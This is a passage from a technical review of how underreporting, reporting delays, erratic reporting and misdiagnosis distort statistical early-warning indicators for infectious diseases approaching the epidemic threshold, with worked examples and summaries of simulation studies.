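Their value for German measles was 0.88, which they interpret as the reproduction number. This is only right if each case infects others exactly one week later. The fit measures persistence from one week to the next, and a value of 0.88 corresponds to a decay time of about eight weeks. In the birth-death-immigration model, R is 1 − 1/(η × decay time), which gives R = 0.87 if people are infectious for a week on average and R = 0.74 if they are infectious for two. The problem is greater for their comparison of 124 countries, which used yearly totals. Their estimates were lower where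 vaccination was higher, as expected (the rank correlation was −0.34), but a year spans many generations of measles, so the estimates mostly reflect whether years with many cases follow one another.

Thinning does not bias the fit over several lags, but the fit is noisy. At ξ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the correlations at lags one and two differ by 0.04, while each estimate from a year of weekly data has an error of roughly 0.14. The lag-two estimate will often exceed the lag-one estimate by chance, which on its own would imply that fluctuations never fade. At λ = 0.5, the correlation at lag one is only 0.06, and distinguishing it from zero with any confidence would take more than 23 years of weekly reports.

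O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, tried the method on 20 years of simulated weekly reports of a disease with an infectious period of 22 days and an R₀ of 0.9. They left out lag zero, where every series correlates perfectly with itself, and accepted an estimate only if the fitted curve matched the correlations well enough. As the reporting probability fell, the accepted estimates did not become clearly less accurate, but fewer of the simulated series produced one. A health authority with poor reporting would often get no estimate. This is better than a wrong one, but the accepted estimates make the method look more accurate than it is because they exclude the least informative series.

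In the same study, longer reporting periods did not solve the problem. When O'Dea and colleagues took one observation every four weeks at R₀ = 0.9, the true number infected still gave many estimates, but fully reported case totals gave none. This is probably because totals over longer periods leave fewer lags at which the correlation is still visible, and the fit needs several.

### When most weeks report nothing

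At low reporting probabilities, most weekly counts are zero. O'Dea and Drake's probability-generating function gives the chance of a zero count. For λ = 0.9, that chance is 7% with full reporting, 49% with a tenth of cases reported and 91% with a hundredth. For λ = 0.5, it is 23%, 83% and 98%.

In the last of these cases, the average is about one report a year, and more than a third of one-year windows contain no reports. The mean and variance of such a window are zero, so F and the autocorrelation are undefined (zero divided by zero). An analyst must skip the window, lengthen it or fill in a value, and any of these choices affects a trend measured with Kendall's tau.

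F is also unreliable in windows with a few reports. It counts pairs of cases in the same week, and at λ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01 fewer than one week in a hundred contains two or more reports. Most one-year windows have no such week, so F is exactly 0, although its true value is 1.87 and unrelated cases would average 1. Occasionally two reports fall in the same week, and F jumps far above its true value. The formula in which F is independent of ξ describes the average over a very long record, and a year of sparse reports is far too short.

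Estimates of F are unstable even when reporting is good. In O'Dea and Drake's simulations of rising transmission, health workers reported half of all cases, and λ rose from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years. Estimates of F from a single series with a one-year window varied about five times as much as F's expected value changed over the decade. O'Dea and Drake concluded that F from one series cannot reliably signal an increase in transmission.

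The number of empty weeks also determines the precision of the fit over several lags. Wilting and Priesemann found that the error depends mainly on the number of non-zero entries in the series, and that a lower sampling fraction increases the error mainly by reducing this number. At λ = 0.9 with 1% of cases reported, a year of weekly data has about five non-zero entries.

A disease near the threshold can then look the same as one that does not spread between people at all. If nobody infects anybody, the correlations are zero at every lag. If the disease is near the threshold but barely reported, the correlations are small and almost the same at each lag (0.07, 0.07 and 0.06). To tell the two cases apart, Wilting and Priesemann test whether the average correlation is above zero. They use a lenient significance level of 0.1 to avoid overlooking a system close to instability. In an early warning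 system, this choice means more false alarms but fewer missed outbreaks.

### Why the reports do not reveal their own completeness

The autocorrelation would be easy to correct if the reporting rate ξ were known, but ξ is difficult to find. Bracher and Held show that thinning multiplies the autocorrelation by 1 − (1 − ξ) × mean/variance, where the mean and variance are those of the reports. With ξ = 0.1, a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.87, this factor is 0.52. Dividing the autocorrelation of the reports, 0.44, by 0.52 gives back the original 0.84.

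The birth-death-immigration model shows why the case series does not supply it. The model has four unknowns (importation ν, transmission λ, removal η and reporting ξ), but the probability of any series of reports depends only on three combinations of them, λ/ν, η − λ and ξην. Very different diseases can share all three, and no statistical method could then tell their reports apart, however long the record. The four diseases in the following table each produce an average of one report a week, an F of 1.87 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.44 that fades by 9.5% a week.

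| Reporting probability ξ | R | Average duration of infection | Imported cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.8 weeks | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.1 weeks | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 week | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.3 days | 3.3 |

Someone who assumes complete reporting would conclude that the disease is well away from the threshold and that each infection lasts nearly three weeks. An analyst who knows from clinical studies that infections last a week can rule out every row but the third. Outside knowledge of one parameter is therefore enough in principle to identify the right row, although all the noise in the fitted decay time carries over to the resulting ξ.

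Bracher and Held reach the same conclusion for a different model, in which the expected number of cases each week depends on earlier cases and a constant inflow. For any underreported series, they can construct a fully reported one with the same mean, variance and correlations at every lag. They compared the underreported and fully reported versions of the model on 1,000 simulated series of 100 observations each. In 97% of the series, the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, differed by less than 1, too little to favour either version.

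A common remedy is to multiply the reports by 1/ξ, as with Reed and colleagues' factor of 79 for pandemic influenza. This is appropriate for estimating how many people fell ill, but it doesn't change the autocorrelation. In Bracher and Held's simulations with a true R of 0.57, multiplying the counts corrected the estimated inflow of cases, but the estimate of R was still too low, just as it was when they ignored underreporting. Their method, which uses the reporting probability during the fit, removed the bias when they supplied the correct probability, but its estimates became more variable as reporting worsened.

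### Estimating the reporting probability from outside

For childhood diseases that leave lasting immunity, researchers can estimate the reporting rate from births. Before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles, so over many years the number of infections was close to the number of births. A region with 100,000 births and 45,000 reported cases a year would have reported about 45% of its infections. Once vaccination begins, researchers have to subtract the children it protects from the number of births. *Characteristics of measles epidemics in China (1951-2004) and implications for elimination* describes a fuller version of this method, which uses a model with births, deaths, migration and vaccination coverage to estimate the reporting rate and the number of susceptible people together from yearly case counts.

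Blood surveys test a sample of people for antibodies, which show past infection, and compare the result with the number of reports. Births and blood surveys both work best when infection is common, but early warning is needed while it is still rare. In the example disease at λ = 0.9, about 520 people in a population of a million are infected each year. A survey of 2,000 people would find about one infection from the past year, and a few false positives would outnumber it.

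Matched records suit rare diseases better. Suppose hospitals list 60 cases of a disease and laboratories list 50, with 30 people on both lists. The laboratories found half of the hospitals' cases, so if they also found half of all cases, the true total is 100. If 45 of those 100 cases were reported to the authorities, the reporting probability is 45%. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. Severely ill people are likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated total too small and the reporting probability too high.

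Estimates for actual diseases differ widely. For rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, Bracher and Held use an estimate that 4.3% of cases in western Germany were reported between 2001 and 2008. They fitted their model to weekly reports from Berlin with this figure and estimated that R ranged from 0.72 in June to 1.02 in December. When they assumed complete reporting, the range was 0.56 to 1.00. Assuming complete reporting lowers the estimate of R slightly near the threshold and by more further below it, as expected from the term (1 − R)/(ξλT). It also makes the seasonal rise in R towards the threshold look steeper than it is.

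The estimate of about 45% reporting for measles in the United States, which Brett and colleagues quote, is based on a review of reporting studies and two local investigations, one of hospitals in Los Angeles County in 1986 and 1989 and one of an outbreak in New York City in 1991. In the example disease at λ = 0.9, 45% reporting would lower the autocorrelation of weekly totals from 0.84 to 0.75, and the rotavirus rate of 4.3% would lower it to 0.25. A health authority that uses either rate for another place or decade assumes that patients there see a doctor, and doctors report cases, as often as in the original studies.

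## Reporting rates that change, and reports that arrive late

A changing reporting probability is a greater problem for early warning than a constant one, because analysts look for a trend in an indicator, not at its level. A probability that stays at 10% weakens the indicators equally every year, so any rise that remains visible comes from the disease. When the probability changes, the indicators rise or fall even if the disease does not. Reporting may change because laboratories buy a better test, a government makes a disease notifiable, or doctors stop looking for an infection they have not seen in years.

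Suppose the example disease (η = ν = 1 per week) stays at λ = 0.9 for ten years while ξ climbs from 0.1 to 0.5. The average weekly report rises from 1 to 5, the variance from 1.9 to 27 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.44 to 0.76. All three rise as they would if the disease were approaching the threshold, although R stays at 0.9. If λ instead rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while half of all cases are reported, the autocorrelation goes from 0.22 to 0.76. Better reporting alone therefore raises the autocorrelation by about 60% as much as this real approach to the threshold does.

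Many simulation tests leave out this problem by holding reporting constant within each run. Brett and colleagues did this in their 2018 study, and *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* used fixed reporting probabilities such as 80% and 60%. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026) assumes that a constant 80% of newly infected people see a doctor. Good results in such tests apply to surveillance that stays the same for years.

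### Four simulated scenarios

O’Dea and Drake tested whether any statistic could distinguish a change in reporting from a change in transmission. They simulated 520 weekly reports of the example disease under four scenarios, 1,000 times each. The table shows the values calculated from the formulas at the start and end of each scenario.

| Scenario | λ | ξ | Mean weekly reports | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Normalised second factorial moment, F |
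|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rises | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 → 5 | 1.4 → 27 | 0.22 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Reporting rises | 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 1 → 5 | 1.9 → 27 | 0.44 → 0.76 | 1.87 |
| Both rise | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 5 | 0.2 → 27 | 0.06 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Transmission rises, reporting falls | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 → 1.9 | 0.22 → 0.44 | 1.43 → 1.87 |

O'Dea and Drake computed the mean and F in a backward window of 52 weeks. The mean rose in both of the first two scenarios, so it could not be used on its own to distinguish the two. The shape of the rise is little help either. Halfway through, the expected mean is 3 if reporting is improving steadily and only 1.7 if transmission is rising, because the effect of transmission accelerates towards the threshold. But a reporting probability that accelerated in the same way would produce the same curve.

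F rose only when transmission did, as the formula predicts, but in any single series the fivefold scatter of the estimates hid the rise. When O'Dea and Drake averaged F over all 1,000 series, a cut-off of 1.5 separated the first 250 weeks from the later ones. A health authority would need many parallel series to do the same.

In the third scenario the mean gave a clearer signal than F. The expected mean grows 25-fold, with transmission and reporting each contributing a factor of five. O'Dea and Drake consider it plausible that both would rise together, since doctors may recognise and report a disease more readily as it becomes common. An alarm based on the mean would be correct here, but the same rule would also raise an alarm in the second scenario, where R does not change.

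The fourth scenario is the most dangerous, because the fall in reporting exactly cancels the effect of rising transmission on the mean. O'Dea and Drake suggest that this could happen if health workers trace fewer contacts and so find fewer cases and isolate fewer infectious people. Their simulation raises λ but keeps the duration of infection constant. In reality, weaker isolation would also lower η, the rate at which people stop transmitting, which would raise R further.

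The autocorrelation still doubles in this scenario, from 0.22 to 0.44, but by the formula it too would end where it started if reporting (ξ) fell from 50% to 3.5% instead of to 10%.

Conventional outbreak detection has the same weakness. O'Dea and Drake note that many methods health agencies use to flag unusual counts are likely to raise an alarm whenever the mean number of reports increases, whatever the reason. They propose adding statistics such as F to these systems rather than replacing the systems.

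### A sudden change inside the window

F and the decay time do not depend on ξ as long as ξ is nearly constant within each window. ξ is close enough to constant in O'Dea and Drake's simulations, where it changes by only 0.04 in a year. They caution that a rapid change would probably shift the expected values of these indicators as well.

A change in reporting can raise the variance and correlation of case counts even when nobody passes the disease on and all cases are imported and unrelated. For example, a new test that triples the share of cases found could raise average reports from two a week to six. In a one-year window with the change in the middle, the variance is about 8, whereas steady reporting of unrelated cases with the same overall mean would give 4, and F is 1.25 instead of 1. The correlations between reports one, two, three and four weeks apart are about 0.47, 0.44, 0.41 and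 0.38, because weeks before the change resemble each other, as do weeks after it.

These correlations look much like those of a disease at λ = 0.9 with a tenth of cases reported. Fitting a curve to them gives a decay time of about 15 weeks and, for a week-long infection, an R of about 0.93, although the true R is 0. The fit over several lags corrects for a low reporting rate but fails badly when the rate jumps. Subtracting a moving average removes only part of the jump because the average takes many weeks to reach the new level. The distortion lasts until the window contains no weeks from before the change.

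The US testing guidance of May 2009 caused a jump in the other direction, cutting the reported share of pandemic influenza cases by about 60%. By the same arithmetic, a window with that change in the middle would overstate F by about 19%.

### Reports that arrive late

Late reports also make the reporting probability change over time. If every case eventually reaches the database but many take weeks to get there, the totals on any given day are nearly complete for older weeks but not for recent ones. The reporting probability therefore falls towards the present, even if the surveillance system has not changed.

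Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*, measured reporting delays for avian influenza in the database of the World Organisation for Animal Health, to which national authorities report outbreaks. When a week ended, the database contained 7.6% of the outbreaks it would eventually list for that week. The share rose to 36.2% after one week, 78.2% after four and 90.1% after eight. Half of the outbreaks took more than 14 days to appear, and one in a hundred took more than 229. Reports of African swine fever arrived more slowly, with 79.1% listed after eight weeks.

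Delays of this size could give conflicting signals. If a disease steadily produces ten unrelated cases a week, the latest weekly total would be less than one and the previous week's less than four. These two low totals would lower the mean, as if the disease were receding, but they would also raise the variance of a one-year window by about a fifth and its lag-1 autocorrelation by about 0.1, as if the threshold were getting closer.

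If reporting delays never changed, an analyst could still get a valid trend by computing each value of the indicator from the data available at the end of its own window, because every value would contain the same distortion. The usual mistake is to compute old values from the completed database and the newest value from incomplete data. Avoiding this mistake requires copies of the database as it stood at each date, but many agencies overwrite old figures when they correct them.

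In *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) saved copies of the Pan American Health Organization's dengue database, which covers 46 countries and territories in the Americas, every week from June 2022 to February 2023 and every day from June 2024. They found delays in 91.4% of countries, and counts took 13.9 weeks on average to reach their final value. The middle half of countries took between 3 and 17 weeks. In a few countries the first figures were too high, which usually happens when laboratory tests later rule out suspected cases.

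The delays also varied over time. Counts took longer to settle around Christmas and New Year in several countries, around a July holiday in Cuba and around Independence Day in Suriname. Holiday closures distort the counts differently where an authority dates cases by publication, as in the US tables in CDC's *MMWR Query Table System*. If an office that normally publishes ten unrelated cases a week closes for one week and publishes twenty the next, the variance of its weekly counts over a year rises from 10 to about 14 and their lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0 to about −0.14.

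Susong and colleagues also found that severe outbreaks delayed reports more than large ones did. They suggest that severely ill patients take up more time from the staff who also have to report cases. They had only two seasons of data, and Brazil accounted for 82.1% of the cases, so the strength of this effect elsewhere is uncertain. The effect matters for early warning because it would make reporting slowest when a situation is getting worse. If outbreaks rise from 100 to 130 a week while the share reported within four weeks falls from 78% to 60%, the count at four weeks stays at 78.

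The simplest remedy is to leave out the most recent weeks, but the faster the disease is changing, the more an analyst misses by doing so. In O'Dea and Drake's scenarios, λ rises by 0.4 over ten years, so an analyst who waits 14 weeks for complete dengue-like counts misses a negligible rise of about 0.01. For COVID-19 in England, a 14-week wait could have covered most of a wave. Typical delays range from days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*.

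### What nowcasting corrects

Nowcasting means estimating the final count for recent weeks from the reports that have arrived so far. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes the usual starting point, a table called the reporting triangle. Each row is a week in which people fell ill, and each column is a reporting delay. Old rows are complete, while recent rows have empty cells on the right where reports have not yet arrived. The complete rows show what share of cases is usually reported by each delay, and the simplest nowcast divides the count so far by that share. For example, if 39 cases have been reported after four weeks, and 78% of cases are usually reported by then, the estimate is 50.

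This works poorly for the newest weeks. With 7.6% of outbreaks visible at the end of a week, one visible outbreak gives an estimate of 13 and none gives 0. If ten outbreaks occurred and each were reported independently, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none of them. Xiang and Zhu found that even a neural network could not use the newest count well. At the end of the week, a version that used the partial count had a prediction error 24.7% higher than a version that ignored it. One week later, the error with the partial count was slightly lower than without it, and after two weeks it was 36.5% lower. For African swine fever, the partial count began to help only after three weeks.

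Of twelve methods tested on 78 weekly dates in 2024 and 2025, the most accurate was a set of decision trees fitted to the number of outbreaks not yet reported. Its error was 18.5% lower than that of the best simpler method for correcting delays. The gain came mainly from countries that reported many outbreaks, and the trees did 6.3% worse for countries with almost no reporting history. Those countries most resemble a place where a disease is still below the epidemic threshold, so the method should help early warning least. The method was also overconfident, since its 80% intervals contained the final count only 70.8% of the time in weeks with outbreaks.

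A nowcast can correct the mean and still distort the indicators. Dividing the newest weekly count of the example disease at λ = 0.9 by 0.076 gives the right average, 10, but a variance of about 219 instead of 97, because the division also enlarges the counting noise. Many nowcasts reduce this noise by smoothing. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* describes a standard approach that smooths the epidemic curve while estimating the delays. Smoothing makes neighbouring weeks more alike, which lowers the variance and raises the autocorrelation, so autocorrelation computed from smoothed nowcasts partly reflects the smoothing.

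Nowcasting also depends on knowing the current reporting delays. The approach in that paper allows delays to change over time, for example when health authorities are overburdened, but there is little evidence yet about delays in the newest weeks. Xiang and Zhu point out that a drop at the end of a curve can mean fewer outbreaks, slower reporting or both, and that a completed database cannot show which.

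Nowcasting cannot recover cases that are never reported. In one simulation, Xiang and Zhu deleted a quarter of all outbreaks before reporting. They aimed to estimate the number of outbreaks eventually reported, which was only 74.9% of the true total, and no method could recover the rest from the database. A perfect nowcast would therefore turn a series with falling completeness into one with constant underreporting, provided that the share of cases never reported stayed the same.

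### Tests, definitions and gaps in the record

The share of infections detected changed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Using real-time ascertainment rate estimate from infection and hospitalization dataset* estimated that it dropped markedly in the Czech Republic in the second half of September 2020, when contact tracing and testing became overloaded. The second wave peaked in early November. If infections rise while the detected share drops, the case count can stay the same, as in O'Dea and Drake's fourth scenario. The drop can serve as a warning, but estimating it required hospital data as well as case counts.

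Expanding testing can cause the opposite error. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* found that in many US states the share of positive tests fell as the number of tests rose, probably because testing had reached people with few or no symptoms. Under its model, five-day trends can be interpreted only if the way people are selected for testing stays the same during those days.

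Wider testing can also change when cases are counted. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* found that daily cases in England trailed the infection rate in a national swab survey by three days between May and December 2020 but led it by seven days in the first half of 2021. When the time from infection to report shortens, late reports of older cases arrive alongside prompt reports of newer ones, so reported cases rise temporarily without any increase in infections.

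A change of case definition can end one series and begin another. In January 2003, the CDC stopped listing acute hepatitis "non-A, non-B" in its main weekly table and gave acute hepatitis C its own category (*Changes in National Notifiable Diseases List and Data Presentation*, 2003). A year earlier, it had removed a separate set of laboratory reports on salmonella and other infections. CDC's 2002 notice of the same title explains that the two surveillance systems used different criteria, such as case definitions, which limited comparison between them. Where both suspected and confirmed cases are available, Brett and colleagues suggest computing the indicators separately for each and comparing the results. More laboratory testing should raise confirmed cases more than suspected ones, whereas more transmission should raise both.

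Brett and colleagues also caution that early warning depends on surveillance continuing when a disease is rare. They cite the removal of mumps from the CDC's weekly report in 2002, but the CDC's notices show a smaller change. Under the 2002 rules, vaccine-preventable diseases that spread between people and cause more than 50 cases a year appeared in Table II, which listed cases by location. The January 2003 notice put mumps in Table I, for diseases with fewer than 300 cases a year. MMWR's *Notifiable Diseases/Deaths in Selected Cities Weekly Information* (2002) shows that Table I contained cumulative totals for the whole country in the August 2002 edition. So mumps stayed in the weekly report, but apparently without a weekly count for each state.

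The model suggests how much such a loss could weaken the warning signal. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one of fifty states with equal importation and full reporting, the autocorrelation of that state's weekly totals rises from 0.33 to 0.84, but that of the national totals rises only to 0.51. The national totals would still contain a signal, but it would not show where the problem is. In 2006 the problem was in the Midwest, where more than 5,000 people caught mumps.

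Reporting may also have declined before the outbreak. *Combining genomics and epidemiology to track mumps virus transmission* attributes the few hundred cases a year in the early 2000s to vaccination, possibly combined with doctors being less likely to suspect mumps. If doctors overlooked cases before 2006 and began looking for them once they knew of the outbreak, the rise in reports exaggerated the rise in infections. By May 2025, CDC's *Weekly cases of notifiable diseases, United States, U.S. Territories, and Non-U.S. Residents* (2025) again listed mumps for each reporting area, with three cases nationwide in one week.

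When reporting stops for a few weeks, the record should show a gap, not a zero. In July 2020 the CDC published incomplete counts from California for 2019 and 2020, then replaced them eleven days later with a "U" for unavailable, according to *NNDSS* (2020). Reading missing weeks as zeros can create a strong false signal. If a disease averages ten unrelated cases a week and four consecutive weeks are missing from a year of data, treating them as zeros raises the variance from 10 to about 16 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.3, nearly that of a fully reported disease at λ = 0.5.

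## Erratic reporting and cases that are something else

The reporting rate can also vary from week to week without any trend. A clinic may report nothing while the nurse who fills in the forms is on leave, or one confirmed case may lead health workers to five more in the same household. Binomial thinning doesn't account for these swings or for reports of people who have a different disease.

### Reports that come in clusters

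Analysts usually describe erratic reporting with the negative binomial distribution. If a period has n true cases, the average number of reports is still ξn, but the variance of the reports is

ξn + (ξn)²/φ

The dispersion parameter φ sets how erratic the reporting is, and a small φ means strong overdispersion. This distribution can arise when the reporting rate fluctuates at random around ξ and takes a new value every week. The standard deviation of that rate, relative to its average, is 1/√φ, which is 10% at φ = 100, 32% at φ = 10 and 100% at φ = 1.

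Brett and colleagues give an extreme example with ten true cases in a week, a reporting probability of ξ = 0.1 and a dispersion parameter of φ = 0.01. The mean number of reports is 1, the variance is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, and the chance of no reports is 95.5%. In the few weeks with any reports, the mean is about 22, more than twice the number of true cases. If each case were reported independently with probability 0.1, the variance would be 0.9 and the chance of no reports would be 35%.

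Missed cases alone cannot produce a variance of 101. The most erratic reporting possible without false reports is all or nothing, where the authority hears of all ten cases in a tenth of such weeks and of none in the rest. The variance is then 9, or φ = 0.125. A larger variance requires reports of cases that did not occur, which the negative binomial distribution allows because it has no upper limit. O’Dea and Drake consider this realistic up to a point, since misdiagnosis and clerical errors can raise reports above the true number. Most of the indicators that Brett and colleagues tested performed poorly at φ = 0.01, but they meant this value as a severe test and consider it unlikely for an emerging disease.

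Over a long record, the true totals have a mean M and a variance V, and the variance of the reports has three parts:

variance = ξ²V + ξM + ξ²(V + M²)/φ

The first part comes from the rise and fall of the true totals, the second from counting noise and the third from erratic reporting. Counting noise grows in proportion to the mean, so it matters less as case numbers rise. Erratic reporting grows with the square of the mean, as fast as the fluctuations that chains of transmission cause, so it remains important up to the threshold.

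O'Dea and Drake also derive the normalised second factorial moment of the reports:

F of the reports = (1 + 1/φ) × (F of the true totals + 1/M)

The next table applies these formulas to weekly reports of the example disease (η = ν = 1 per week) with half of all cases reported. At this reporting probability, φ = 1 means that reporting is roughly as erratic as that of an office that reports every case in half of the weeks and none in the others.

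| Reporting | Variance, λ = 0.5 | Variance, λ = 0.9 | Lag-1 autocorrelation, λ = 0.5 | Lag-1 autocorrelation, λ = 0.9 | F, λ = 0.5 | F, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (binomial) | 1.4 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| φ = 100 | 1.9 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| φ = 10 | 2.1 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| φ = 1 | 3.9 | 79 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 3.85 | 3.94 |

F hardly rises towards the threshold in any of the negative binomial rows, even at φ = 100, where reporting is nearly regular. Its formula includes the term 1/M because a single case can produce more than one report under this distribution. As transmission rises, the true totals grow and 1/M shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, which cancels most of the rise F would otherwise show. O'Dea and Drake class F as a good indicator under both reporting models because neither formula contains ξ, but in this example the negative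 binomial version responds little to transmission. They simulated rising transmission only with the binomial model.

F does change with φ. If λ stays at 0.5 and φ falls from 10 to 5, F rises from 2.12 to 2.31, about four times as much as it would if λ rose to 0.9 while φ stayed at 10. Slightly more erratic reporting would therefore look like a disease approaching the threshold. If reporting becomes more regular while the disease emerges, with φ rising from 5 to 10 and λ from 0.5 to 0.9, F falls from 2.31 to 2.17.

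With independent reporting, the autocorrelation rises to 1 at the threshold, but with erratic reporting it reaches only φ/(φ + 1 + ν/η). In the example, this limit is 0.98 at φ = 100, 0.83 at φ = 10 and 0.33 at φ = 1. Imported cases now lower the limit, because they raise the totals, and with them the reporting errors, by more than they raise the fluctuations. With ten imported cases a week instead of one, the limit at φ = 10 drops from 0.83 to 0.48.

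### Measurement error in general

The decay time survives all this. O'Dea and Drake prove it by writing the reports as ξn + e, where e is the reporting error. The error averages zero whatever the true number of cases, and errors in different weeks are independent. It therefore adds to the variance of the reports but not to the covariance between one week and another. Nothing in the argument is specific to disease reports, so it holds for any slowly varying quantity that someone measures with independent errors:

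variance of the measurements = signal variance + error variance

autocorrelation of the measurements = signal autocorrelation × signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The error reduces the correlation by the same factor at every lag, as thinning does, so fitting several lags still gives the decay time if the series is long enough. At φ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the correlations at lags one, two and three are 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21, which are too close together to distinguish in a year of weekly data.

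An error of constant size mainly hides the early part of the approach to the threshold. Suppose a survey counted the number of people infected each week with a standard error of five people. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the true variance would rise from 4 to 100 and the true autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.90. The measured variance would rise from 29 to 125 and the measured autocorrelation from 0.08 to 0.72. Near the threshold the signal is much larger than the error, so the warning appears, but late.

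Less accurate counting raises the variance and lowers the autocorrelation, and more accurate counting does the reverse. Critical slowing down raises both, so requiring both to rise helps avoid mistaking a drift in measurement error for critical slowing down. Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, apply this rule to an ecological model and trust a rising autocorrelation only if the standard deviation rises too. The rule does not protect against a rising reporting probability, which also raises both indicators.

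The assumption that reporting errors are independent can fail. When health workers trace the contacts of a confirmed measles patient, the search can last several weeks, because each new generation of cases falls ill about a week and a half after the last. That chain of cases is then over-represented in several successive reports, so their errors are correlated. The measured autocorrelation becomes an average of the signal's autocorrelation and the error's, weighted by their variances. Fitting several lags no longer removes the error, because the fitted decay time partly reflects how long the contact tracing lasted.

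Ecologists studied noisy indicators before epidemiologists did, but most of their results concern random disturbances to populations rather than counting errors. In an often-cited 2012 study, Perretti and Munch reported that the standard indicators fail at noise levels common in ecosystems. Their model contains adult predatory fish, the young of those predators, and smaller fish that eat the young. Fishing pressure on the adults rises until the predators collapse and the smaller fish take over. The noise consists of random disturbances to the population of smaller fish, and the model includes no counting errors. Such a disturbance changes the number of fish and so affects later years, whereas a counting error has no effect on the next count.

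Heßler and Kamps reran the same model with disturbances that were independent, moderately persistent or strongly persistent, each at three strengths. They confirmed that the standard indicators perform poorly in general, but disagreed with Perretti and Munch about which is best. Perretti and Munch had favoured the standard deviation, which Heßler and Kamps found uninformative. They could rely only on the autocorrelation, and only after removing the seasonal cycle. They preferred to estimate directly how strongly the system returns to equilibrium, which took about 50 data points a year. Olajide and colleagues, who put the noise in disease transmission, found that the variance does better than the autocorrelation when noise is strong. Because the three studies rank the indicators differently, none of them is a safe guide to choosing one for noisy case reports.

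Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, asked how often indicators raise false alarms or miss a real transition. They fitted two models to a data series, one for a stable system and one for a system slowly losing stability. They then simulated 500 series from each fitted model and refitted both models to every series. The more the results from the two sets overlap, the less the data can distinguish a stable system from one losing stability. Common indicators had high error rates even under favourable assumptions, including the assumption that each data point equals the true state of the system, since the likelihood they use has no term for measurement error. Counting errors would add to the error rates they report.

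### Positive tests for other diseases

A patient with fever and a rash may have measles, but rubella, parvovirus, dengue and chikungunya cause similar symptoms. A laboratory test's sensitivity is the share of people with measles who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without measles who test negative. Imperfect sensitivity removes true cases from the count, as underreporting does, but the loss is small when sensitivity is 90%. Imperfect specificity adds people with other illnesses to the measles count.

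The number of false cases depends on how common the other illnesses are. If 20 of 1,000 patients with a rash have measles, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity finds 18 of them and gives 98 false positives, so more than four in five positive results are wrong. The share of positive results that are wrong is highest when the target disease is rare, which is when an early warning would be useful.

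The harm false positives do to an indicator depends on their timing. Let p be the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, and let B be the average number of other illnesses tested per week. If these illnesses occur independently of each other, false positives add pB to both the mean and the variance of the reports and nothing to the covariance between weeks, so they act like measurement error of constant size. If the other illnesses come in outbreaks and their weekly totals have variance W, false positives add pB + p²(W − B) to the variance and also add covariance between weeks.

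If 20 people with unrelated rash illnesses are tested for the example disease each week, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives two false positives a week. At λ = 0.5, these raise the variance of the weekly reports from 3.2 to 5.2 and lower the autocorrelation from 0.32 to 0.19. At λ = 0.9, the variance goes from 80 to 82 and the autocorrelation from 0.83 to 0.81, so the rise towards the threshold is as clear as it was without the false positives.

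Suppose nearly the same number of other illnesses comes from a single rubella outbreak, with 100 cases a week for ten weeks and none during the rest of the year. At λ = 0.5, the variance in a one-year window rises from 3.2 to about 21 and the autocorrelation from 0.32 to about 0.7, not far below its value at λ = 0.9. Both fall when the outbreak leaves the window. The number of false positives is similar from one week to the next, so a fit over several lags would measure the duration of the rubella outbreak.

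### Measles with rubella in the background

O'Dea and Drake noted that separating transmission from reporting may be harder than their model suggests, partly because measles can be confused with rubella. Arnold and Ferrari simulated that confusion in a preprint. They added patients with fever and a rash from other causes to the 100 emerging and 100 non-emerging measles series described earlier. Every patient took a test, and only positive results entered the monthly totals. The tests' sensitivity and specificity were equal and ranged from 80% to 100%.

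The background illness was either steady, with an independent random number of patients each day, or a simulated rubella epidemic plus a small steady component for other causes of rash. On average, it produced either as many cases as measles (light) or seven times as many (heavy). Arnold and Ferrari set the amount of rubella through vaccination. In the heavy version, only about 10% of newborns were vaccinated against rubella, so large outbreaks recurred. In the light version, coverage was 84% or 87% (the paper gives both figures). Their rubella has an R₀ of 5, so coverage above 80% should keep it below the epidemic threshold.

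The table shows |AUC − 0.5| for each indicator, where 0 is no better than guessing and 0.5 is perfect separation. All columns except the first are for a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

| Indicator | Perfect test | Steady, light | Steady, heavy | Rubella-like, light | Rubella-like, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
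| Mean | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
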